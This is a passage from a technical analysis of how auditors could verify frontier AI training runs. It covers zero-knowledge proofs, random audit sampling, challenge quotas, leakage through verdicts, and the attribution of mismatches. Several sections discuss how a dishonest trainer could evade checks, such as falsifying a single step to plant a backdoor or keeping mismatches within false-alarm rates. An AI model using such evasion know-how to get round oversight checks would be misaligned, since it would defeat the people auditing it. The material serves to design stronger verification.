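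Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model instead of the training step. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The researchers estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, based on adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations on artificial data. Such a proof could help in a dispute about what a model can do, or about whether it predicts a forbidden document suspiciously well, but it cannot show how the trainer obtained the weights.

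Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving all of a large training run would have an overhead of about 500,000 times. One training step of Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly six seconds on 16,000 H100s, so proving it with that overhead would occupy the same cluster for about 35 days.

A trainer would also have to connect the proof to its earlier record. These systems use polynomial commitments, but a trainer that followed Verde would have ordinary hashes. It would have to prove that the hashes and the commitments refer to the same weights, or make polynomial commitments during training. Liang and colleagues measured commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one A100. At that rate, committing to one checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would take 14 to 16 hours on one GPU, which is practical for occasional checkpoints but not for every step.

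### Why the proof may cover a different calculation

All of these systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, where the order of additions makes no difference. GPUs use floating-point numbers and round as they go. Earlier systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and prove the calculation on this converted copy. Liang and colleagues chose this approach because it reduces the computation needed for the proof.

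An approximate copy may be good enough to show that a model gave a certain answer, but it is much less useful in a dispute about training, because the copy's updated weights will not match the recorded hash. If the proof keeps 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.000015. At the peak of Meta's learning-rate schedule, an update moves a weight by up to roughly 0.00008, about five times that minimum. By the end of the schedule, the largest updates are only about a twentieth of the minimum, so they round to zero and the copy stops learning.

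Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's own arithmetic, so that the trainer doesn't have to train with fixed-point numbers and accept their effects on the model. They split each number into a sign, an exponent and a whole number, and write the rounding rules as constraints. In bfloat16, for example, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 2.5 is 160 × 2⁻⁶. The proof checks that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the exponents add up to −13, which gives 3.75. It then checks that the GPU correctly added this product to its 32-bit running total and rounded the result. Activation functions are easier to prove, because a 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values and a table can list the output for each.

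### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build this arithmetic into a larger system for pretraining. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer writes a specification of one complete training step. It covers the layers, optimizer, number formats, data order, random seeds and communication between chips. The trainer publishes a commitment to the specification, the data and the initial weights, and keeps the contents private.
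2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The trainer runs one step on them from the initial weights and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash six tensors per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes in a chain. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between servers.
4. The auditor has committed to a secret random seed in advance. After the trainer's record is complete, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The trainer therefore can't confine its cheating to places that nobody will examine.
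5. The trainer re-runs the chosen parts and gives the results to a public checking program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves another program ran correctly. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

The paper illustrates the check with a two-layer network split between two servers. The auditor picks an entry in the first layer's output. The checking program confirms that the relevant inputs and weights match the commitments, recalculates the entry and looks up the activation function. It then confirms that the result appears in the right place in the message that the network device recorded. A trainer that invented its tensors would also have to make them match the recorded traffic.

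The specification allows only a fixed list of operations, which also makes disguised training code harder to use. Code that copies weights out of the data would need an operation outside the list, so the checking program would reject it without anyone reading the code.

### What it would cost

The trainer's estimated overhead is about 2% to 10% of the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's. Most of it comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, and that part is extrapolated from measurements of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that the target values for the full system have not yet been measured.

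The range leaves out some likely overhead. Meta split each matrix among eight GPUs, which then had to add up their partial results. Nvidia's standard software does not always add large results in the same order, and the faster of its two repeatable settings lost 64% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a custom routine to solve this, but have not built one.

Proving a step may also need more storage than the 81 terabytes budgeted, which would hold the weights from the last 100 steps, or about ten minutes of training at six seconds a step. Proving an optimizer update also requires Adam's averages, and storing the full state for 100 steps would take about 490 terabytes. If a dispute arose months later, the trainer would have to rebuild the step from an older checkpoint.

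They estimate that proving a full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. This is feasible only because the proof checks 4,605 random entries in most of the matrices instead of every entry. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − 0.01)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

But if only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the sample catches the error less than 5% of the time. Sampling the steps has the same weakness. With 1,000 steps sampled from a run of a million, a trainer that cheated in only one step would escape detection 99.9% of the time.

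The seven-hour estimate also assumes 2,048 tokens, while Meta's full batch was about 8,000 times larger. Each entry of a weight gradient adds up one product per token, so its proof grows with the batch. Proving the weight gradients for the full batch would take about 71 days on 1,024 GPUs with the same number of samples. The auditor could shorten this by also sampling parts of the batch, but would be more likely to miss a change.

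### How far away it is

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. Their estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems.

They consider the proof of backpropagation the riskiest part. Nobody has proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, and their first target is a model of only a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. A second problem is matching network traffic to tensors, because Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for the bytes it sends. A third is attention, whose backward pass currently runs 23% to 82% slower in repeatable mode.

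The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, where each token's path depends on the data, so the trainer can't specify it in advance. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples. Many leading models use one or both, so even a successful prototype would leave much of current frontier training outside the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard both as extensions to the design and suggest starting with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is correct.

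### What the proof reveals about the architecture

Most proofs leave the architecture public, because the challenger needs the list of constraints to check a proof. Even the number of messages can reveal the model's dimensions. A sumcheck of 14 rounds, for example, implies a matrix dimension between 8,193 and 16,384. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the architecture.

Architecture-private proofs hide more of the model's architecture. Allen and colleagues report that they can conceal details such as the structure of a convolutional network, an older type of image model, but are less efficient. This is usually because the proof must be padded to fit the largest architecture it could describe. The challenger still learns that size limit and which kinds of operation the system supports.

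Padding also has to cover every part of the model. In tests reported in *NanoZK* (2026), proving a feed-forward block took about 6.3 seconds whether the model's vectors had 64 or 768 entries, because the proof always reserved the same space. Proving attention took longer for larger vectors, so anyone who timed both proofs could still estimate the vector size.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hide the architecture by making the specification a private input to the public checking program. Their formal analysis nevertheless treats the training schedule, proof sizes and sampled positions as public. If the trainer must also prove that it stayed below a compute limit, each step's proof includes a public running total of operations. A rival that knows the number of steps and the batch size can use this total to estimate the number of weights. The trainer could prevent this by keeping the total private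 and proving only that it is below the limit.

A new optimizer is harder to hide. If the public program supports only SGD, Adam and AdamW, the trainer has to ask for its own update rule to be added, which reveals the rule. Supporting a longer list of basic operations would let the trainer describe the rule privately, but would probably make the proof slower. Each type of GPU also needs its own arithmetic rules. Unless the program includes rules for many chips, the choice of rules shows which hardware the trainer used.

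The network device creates another difficulty because the auditor is supposed to own it but must not learn its secret key. The formal version of the protocol adds this key to stop the auditor from testing guesses against the device's hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open what happens if someone breaks into the device or if it colludes with the trainer.

### Proving only the sensitive part

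A prover can reduce computation by proving only the secret parts of a model and leaving the rest to an ordinary dispute game. *opp/ai* (2024) proposes this for AI services on blockchains, accepting "small concessions in privacy" in exchange for this saving. *opML* (2024) suggests using zero-knowledge proofs for a model's early layers and the dispute game for later ones, mainly to protect the user's input.

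The challenger can see the activations that cross the dividing line, because they are inputs to the open part. The challenger may be able to recover the text from these activations, especially if the trainer fine-tuned a public model.

A secret layer between two open ones is more exposed, because the challenger sees both its inputs and its outputs. A few sequences are normally enough to solve for a single matrix, and a rival could copy a more complicated layer by training on the same inputs and outputs.

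Training also leaks information through the gradients that pass back across the boundary between open and hidden layers, and through the new pairs of inputs and outputs that every step produces. The optimizer updates the open layers too, so a challenger who sees their weights, running averages and gradients can work out the optimizer's settings and possibly its formula. A trainer with a secret optimizer would therefore have to prove the update in every layer, including those it is otherwise willing to show.

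The opp/ai design relies partly on making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. This may suit a small commercial model, but a competitor could afford a much more expensive attack to obtain a frontier laboratory's weights.

### Sharing the secrets among several referees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. In a training dispute, the trainer could split each secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and give one share to each of two referees. Neither share reveals anything on its own, but the referees could recover the secret numbers if they colluded and combined their shares.

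Each referee can add its shares locally, but multiplication needs help. Before the calculation, the referees receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. To multiply the secrets x and w, they reveal only the masked differences d = x − a and e = w − b, and use

xw = ab + d·b + e·a + d·e

The referees can calculate shares of the right side without learning x or w. The same method works for whole matrices. For one feed-forward multiplication, each referee would send about a billion masked numbers, or about eight gigabytes at eight bytes per number.

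This again works for whole numbers but does not reproduce a GPU's rounding. The referees could round exactly with a scrambled circuit, like the scrambled computations in Aumann and Lindell's scheme, but would have to send far more data. Suppose one multiplication and addition takes 5,000 logic gates and each gate takes 32 bytes. One output entry would then need 2.6 gigabytes, and the whole feed-forward multiplication would need over an exabyte. The circuit is therefore practical only after bisection has narrowed the dispute to a single entry.

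These are rough calculations, and nobody appears to have published measurements of the overhead for a disputed operation from language-model training. Liao and colleagues mention two systems, Drynx and zkMLaaS, that check training updates by combining multi-party computation with proofs, but both do so only for simple models.

When the trainer holds all the secrets, a zero-knowledge proof is the better choice because it does not depend on referees staying honest. Multi-party computation is more useful when the challenger has secrets too. For example, a publisher might want to search the training data for its unpublished manuscripts without showing those manuscripts to the trainer.

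### What a valid proof cannot settle

An honest trainer can fail to prove a disputed step. Chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices, and if one changed a recorded tensor, no valid proof of that step exists. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a large run, and they don't yet have a reliable way to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes. A trainer that has lost the data behind a sampled commitment also fails, because if the auditor could pick a replacement, a dishonest trainer could avoid incriminating samples.

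A proof also cannot show that the committed record describes the run that actually took place. A trainer could train one model on forbidden data and another on permitted data, and publish commitments only for the second. Every proof about the second model would be valid. Cheating would be even easier if the trainer made its commitments after the run, because it could then choose any starting weights, perform one honest step and prove that step.

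Publishing the commitments during training rules out the second trick, and the network device makes the first harder. If the trainer runs more steps than it declares, the device will count more exchanges between servers than the declared steps would produce. But it cannot detect traffic between GPUs inside one server, or anything in a data centre without such a device. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task and suggest using power measurements, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

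## Limits on challenges, and how much they leak

A rival that can raise disputes freely can copy a model one piece at a time. The 378 feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 405B hold about four fifths of its weights. If the rival can choose which operation is checked and see whatever the trainer reveals, it could invent 378 disagreements, lose every dispute and still obtain most of the model.

Rules on who may challenge what, and how often, can keep challenges from leaking secrets, but each rule also makes a dishonest trainer harder to catch. Researchers have tried random checks on small and medium-sized models. Nobody has tested a full set of such rules in a dispute between laboratories, so estimates of their effects there rest mostly on calculation.

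### Who picks the step

A challenger that chooses which step to re-run can follow up a tip, but it can also target the most valuable material. If the trainer chooses instead, it will pick a step it ran honestly. The usual solution, as in the proposal for zero-knowledge proofs, is to choose the step at random after the trainer has committed to its records.

The random numbers must come from a source neither side controls. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) would take them from an event after the commitment, such as the next block of a public ledger. The two parties can also flip a coin remotely. Each commits to a random number, both then open their commitments, and the sum determines which step is re-run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol in its design for a device that guards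 a data centre's network connection. The party that opens its number last sees the result first and may quit if it dislikes the result, so the agreement has to count quitting as a refusal.

Picking steps at random for re-running ignores any evidence about where the violation occurred. If an engineer reports that step 400,000 used forbidden data, a random sample of 2,300 steps from a million has a 0.23% chance of including it. Even a general suspicion, such as that the training data was poisoned, can make detection more likely. *Trusting What You Cannot See* calculates the odds of catching a provider that poisons 10% of its training examples. Checking a random 20% of all blocks catches it 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks that take in data catches it 98% of the time.

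### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share p of the trainer's records is false, and a check exposes a false record whenever it lands on one. A single random check misses with probability 1 − p. If n checks are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the trainer is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 90% chance of catching a run in which 0.1% of the records are false, 0.999ⁿ has to fall to 0.1, which gives

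n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,300

The formula does not include the length of the run, so a run of ten million steps needs no more checks than a run of one million. Cankaya and colleagues put the number of checks needed for 96% confidence at 3,200.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on networks with at most 500,000 parameters. They faked part of each run and re-ran ten randomly drawn segments of 50 steps. When half the run was fake, they caught every case. When a tenth was fake, 31% to 49% of the runs went undetected, depending on the type of network, against a predicted maximum of 35%. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments were drawn, but one run passed even though one of the re-run segments was partly fake. The trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the tolerance was loose enough for the other 15 to pass.

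Random checks are still unlikely to catch a trainer that falsifies only one step, for instance to plant a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching one altered segment in their own short runs at 1.5% to 12%.

They also suggest a test that covers every segment without opening any of them. The referee confirms that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the final hash matches the submitted model. This stops a trainer from committing to one run and submitting the model from another.

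### What the same checks expose

If each check opened one randomly chosen feed-forward matrix in plain form, the chance that a given matrix stayed closed through all 2,300 checks would be

(1 − 1/378)²³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

The checks would therefore expose about 99.8% of the 378 matrices, leaving an average of less than one matrix secret. The table's detection rates for 100, 300 and 1,000 checks come from Cankaya, and its other figures follow from the two formulas.

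| Random checks | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records | Share of matrices exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 23% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 55% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 93% |
| 2,300 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 99.8% |

This treats matrices from different steps as parts of one model, which is reasonable only if the weights barely change between the sampled steps. Over a whole run the weights change a great deal, so a matrix from step 50,000 is of little use when combined with one from step 900,000. But late in training they change slowly. If Meta's run had followed its full learning-rate schedule, the learning rate would have stayed below 4% of its peak throughout the last tenth of the run. About 230 of the 2,300 checks would fall in that tenth, and they would expose 46% of the matrices in nearly final form.

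Ge and colleagues suggest checking the more valuable phases of training more often, with hidden probabilities that differ from step to step. If p(t) is the probability of checking step t, the chance of catching a given set of false steps is

P = 1 − ∏ (1 − p(t))

where the product runs over the false steps. They have not tested this version. Suppose the last tenth of the run received half of the 2,300 checks. The chance of catching a single false step there would rise from 0.23% to 1.15%, but the share of matrices exposed in nearly final form would rise from 46% to 95%. The phase in which a cheat could do most damage is also the one a thief would most like to see.

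Opening less at each check eases the conflict. If a check opened only the 16,384 weights behind one output entry, 2,300 checks would expose about 0.01% of the model. But p would then be the share of false entries, and a trainer that falsified one entry in a million would escape detection more than 99% of the time. A guarded room, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof avoids opening anything to the challenger. The number of checks then affects the resources needed and how much the verdicts themselves can leak.

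### Quotas

A quota on checks directly limits how much the trainer has to reveal. With a quota of 100, at most 100 matrices will be opened, but a run in which 0.1% of the records are false has a nine in ten chance of passing.

A fixed quota is also easy to exploit if segments are drawn during training. In the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits to its records after each epoch (one pass through the data), and then learns which segments it must keep for checking. Once the full quota has been drawn, the trainer can fake the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding on each segment separately, with the same probability every time, so that past draws can't be used to predict later ones. They have not implemented this or the public ledger their scheme needs.

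*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that replays each training step with a set probability. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters, and at the largest size training took up to 1.19 times as long. The system also records a fingerprint of the weights at every step, designed so that a change can escape detection only if it alters many weights at once. The replays happen alongside the training, so no outsider has to see the replayed step. However, the working version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machine. It also assumes that the verifier can see at least the finished model, which a laboratory would not show a rival.

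With a probability of 0.23% per step, a run of a million steps would have 2,300 checks on average, and between about 2,200 and 2,400 in 95% of cases. Every step is equally likely to be checked, but the trainer no longer has a guaranteed maximum number of checks. The parties could keep a fixed quota by drawing all the steps after training ends, but the trainer would have to store every record until then. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, keeping only one epoch of records at a time needed 5 to 17 times less space.

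The parties also have to decide whether each challenger gets its own quota or all challengers share one for the run. With separate quotas, a rival can set up several companies and combine their quotas. With a shared quota, a friend of the trainer can use it up on harmless steps. A shared quota of random checks is safer, because the friend cannot choose which steps are checked.

### Deposits and penalties

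Under a deposit scheme, the challenger pays a sum D before the check and loses it if the record turns out to be correct. To deter a challenger who wants to steal secrets, D has to exceed the value of what the check would reveal.

The deposit, D, also deters honest challengers. If a challenger thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular step is false, and would gain B by proving it, challenging is worthwhile only if 0.1 × B is more than 0.9 × D. B therefore has to be more than nine times the deposit. A newspaper with a good case may be unable to afford the deposit, while a rival laboratory could treat it as the price of the information. A cash deposit would hardly matter in a dispute between states.

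Penalizing unfounded challenges makes even less sense when checks are random. If 0.1% of a run's records are false, 999 of every 1,000 checks will find nothing wrong, even though the trainer is guilty. If the challenger lost its deposit each time, it would lose about 1,000 deposits, on average, before finding a false record.

It therefore seems better to make random checks free within the quota and require a deposit only from a challenger that wants to choose the step. A challenger with a true but weak tip would still have to risk its deposit.

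### What a verdict can carry

A guarded room that releases only "pass" or "fail" leaks at most one bit per check. If the challenger's computer is malicious, it can increase the total leak by choosing when to disagree with the other computers, so that the pattern of failed checks encodes a message to someone outside.

Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each deliberate fault. *McFIL* (2023) describes a similar leak in dual execution, a cryptographic method in which two parties each prepare a scrambled version of the same computation and compare the results. A cheating party can prepare a different computation, so that whether the results match depends on the other party's private data. Each run then reveals one bit of that data.

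Cankaya's figure is correct for a single check that either fails or does not. Over a series of checks, the position of each fault also carries information. Three faults can fall among 2,300 checks in

(2,300 × 2,299 × 2,298) / 6 ≈ 2 × 10⁹

different ways, which is enough to encode about 31 bits, ten times as much as counting one bit per fault would suggest.

This leak is tiny compared with the weights, which for Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits when stored as 16-bit numbers. Short secrets are at greater risk. Nine such audits could leak a complete 256-bit key, and anyone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. In the earlier example of a rival with 2⁴⁰ possible settings files, one audit would reduce the list to about 500.

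Some information can leak even with the agreed fault budget that Cankaya proposes. A budget of seven faults in 2,300 checks would leak 66 bits, and 35 faults would be enough to leak the whole key.

The budget can also help a dishonest trainer hide false records. A run with 0.1% false records produces an average of only 2.3 mismatches in 2,300 checks. If the parties ignored up to three mismatches as ordinary faults, they would let this run pass about 80% of the time. They would need about 6,700 checks for a 90% chance of seeing a fourth mismatch. They should therefore investigate every mismatch and use the budget only to decide when to suspect the checking equipment itself.

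The referee can close most of this channel by releasing a single verdict on all 2,300 checks instead of the individual results, so that the whole audit reveals one bit. However, the challenger has to wait longer, and one innocent mismatch fails the entire run unless the referee resolves it inside the room.

The timing of answers can also leak information, so it needs its own rule. A device that could delay each answer by up to a second, in steps of a millisecond, would leak about ten more bits per check, or 23,000 bits over the audit. Releasing answers at fixed times removes this channel, as it does for replies during bisection. A missed deadline counts as another fault against the budget.

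### Fraud, fault or missing metadata

A mismatch does not show whether the cause was fraud, a hardware error or missing replay metadata. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A member that cheats has less to fear if it can blame the equipment, but an agreement whose members treat every glitch as a violation would soon collapse. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

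Innocent mismatches could be as common as the fraud the checks are meant to catch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that there could be up to 1,000 unnoticed chip errors. If there were 1,000, and each spoiled a different step out of a million, 0.1% of the steps would fail a re-run. An audit that re-ran 2,300 whole steps would then have a 90% chance of finding a mismatch in an honest trainer's work, the same as for the dishonest trainer above.

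Imprecise re-runs add false alarms. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the re-execution stage wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of one image classifier, because some of its GPU operations did not always give the same bits.

Statistics can help separate rounding noise from real changes. *DiFR* (2025) considers two hypotheses. Either the provider followed the agreed specification and harmless numerical noise explains the differences, or the provider changed something, such as the model or the number format. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate how much variation is legitimate for models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Both papers study models answering requests. In training, an altered step also changes every later step, so their thresholds may not carry over.

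The pattern of mismatches can also help identify their cause. A missing setting should affect many steps, and supplying it should make the mismatches disappear. A flipped bit in memory should at first change a single binary digit of one number. Planting a backdoor would normally take many changes. But a cheat who knows these patterns can imitate them, and a reader commenting on Cankaya's draft objects that a cheat could deliberately keep its mismatches within the range of ordinary false alarms until the other side learned to ignore them. The objection seems right to the extent that the false-alarm rate limits how reliable any procedure for investigating mismatches can be.

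### A ladder of disclosure

Each further inquiry into a mismatch reveals more of what the trainer wants to keep secret. Cankaya does not specify the stages of disclosure that the parties should agree on. For a check that begins in a guarded room, they could look like this:

| Rung | What the referee does | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats the check on the same machines | One more "pass" or "fail" |
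| 2 | Repeats it on other machines, with corrected metadata | Whether the first metadata were wrong |
| 3 | Releases an agreed measure of the mismatch | A few dozen bits, such as the number of wrong entries |
| 4 | Finds the first wrong operation by bisection | Its position, and perhaps its type |
| 5 | Reads the inputs of that operation | From a few dozen bytes to 14 gigabytes |
| 6 | Examines the code, logs and data around the step | Training methods, hardware details and samples of text |
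| 7 | Re-runs the whole training | Potentially every checkpoint, all the data and all the code |

The first rung deals with temporary faults in the checking equipment, and the second with missing metadata. Rungs three to five can show whether the error looks like a flipped bit. If it does not, the referee needs the sixth rung to look for intent, because the referee can learn why somebody changed a number only from logs, code and people.

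Even a full re-run may not settle the dispute. If a chip error altered the original run at step 300,000, an honest re-run from the beginning will diverge from the record at that step and probably never match it again. The referee would have to restart from the recorded checkpoint after the error, which means trusting that part of the record.

A malicious device can use the ladder to obtain more than the few bits its faults encode, because each unexplained fault may lead the referee to climb another rung. The challenger should therefore have no say in when to climb. Machines can handle the first four rungs without showing anyone the weights or data, and the referee should have to give a reason before any person reads the material on the fifth.

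Cankaya wants the procedure to reliably find either technical error or malice. That may be too much to expect, since one false step can look exactly like one chip error. The parties need a third outcome, "unexplained", and a limit on how many such results one run may have. They could set the limit from tests on runs that both sides know to be honest. If the limit is low, some honest trainers would fail, but raising it would let cheats get away with more false steps.

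### When the trainer refuses

Under Cankaya's simple rule, a trainer fails if it cannot open a challenged hash, even if it lost the record by accident. If a trainer has lost 0.1% of its records to failed disks, 2,300 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one lost record.

Automatically ruling against a trainer that refuses a challenge also lets rivals use challenges as threats. A trainer may have a new optimizer worth more than the dispute, or medical files that it has no right to show anyone. A rival can direct a challenge at that material, and the trainer must then either reveal it or lose the case.

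Allowing refusals without consequence would make the checks useless. A dishonest trainer knows which of its records are false, and an average sample contains 2.3 of them, so it would need only two or three refusals to pass. Drawing extra steps after each refusal does little to stop this, because ten extra checks have only a 1% chance of finding another false record. An even chance would take about 690 extra checks.

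A better rule would let the trainer refuse a particular method of checking but not the check itself. If the trainer won't show a step to a human referee, it can pay for a re-run in a guarded room or an enclave, or for a proof if one is practical. If it rejects every method, it loses the benefit of the claim, such as a certificate that the run stayed below a compute limit, but the referee does not declare that the trainer broke the limit. A commercial customer might accept that outcome, but a rival state probably wouldn't, because a government secretly breaking a treaty would gladly give up a certificate to avoid a finding against it.

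If the trainer has lost its record of a state, it can rebuild that state from an earlier checkpoint and check it against the committed hash, as long as the commitment survives. If the last surviving checkpoint is 1,000 steps back, this takes the original cluster roughly 100 minutes at about six seconds a step. Rebuilding again depends on repeatable arithmetic and complete records, so the parties should agree before the run begins which checkpoints, batches and metadata the trainer must keep, and for how long.
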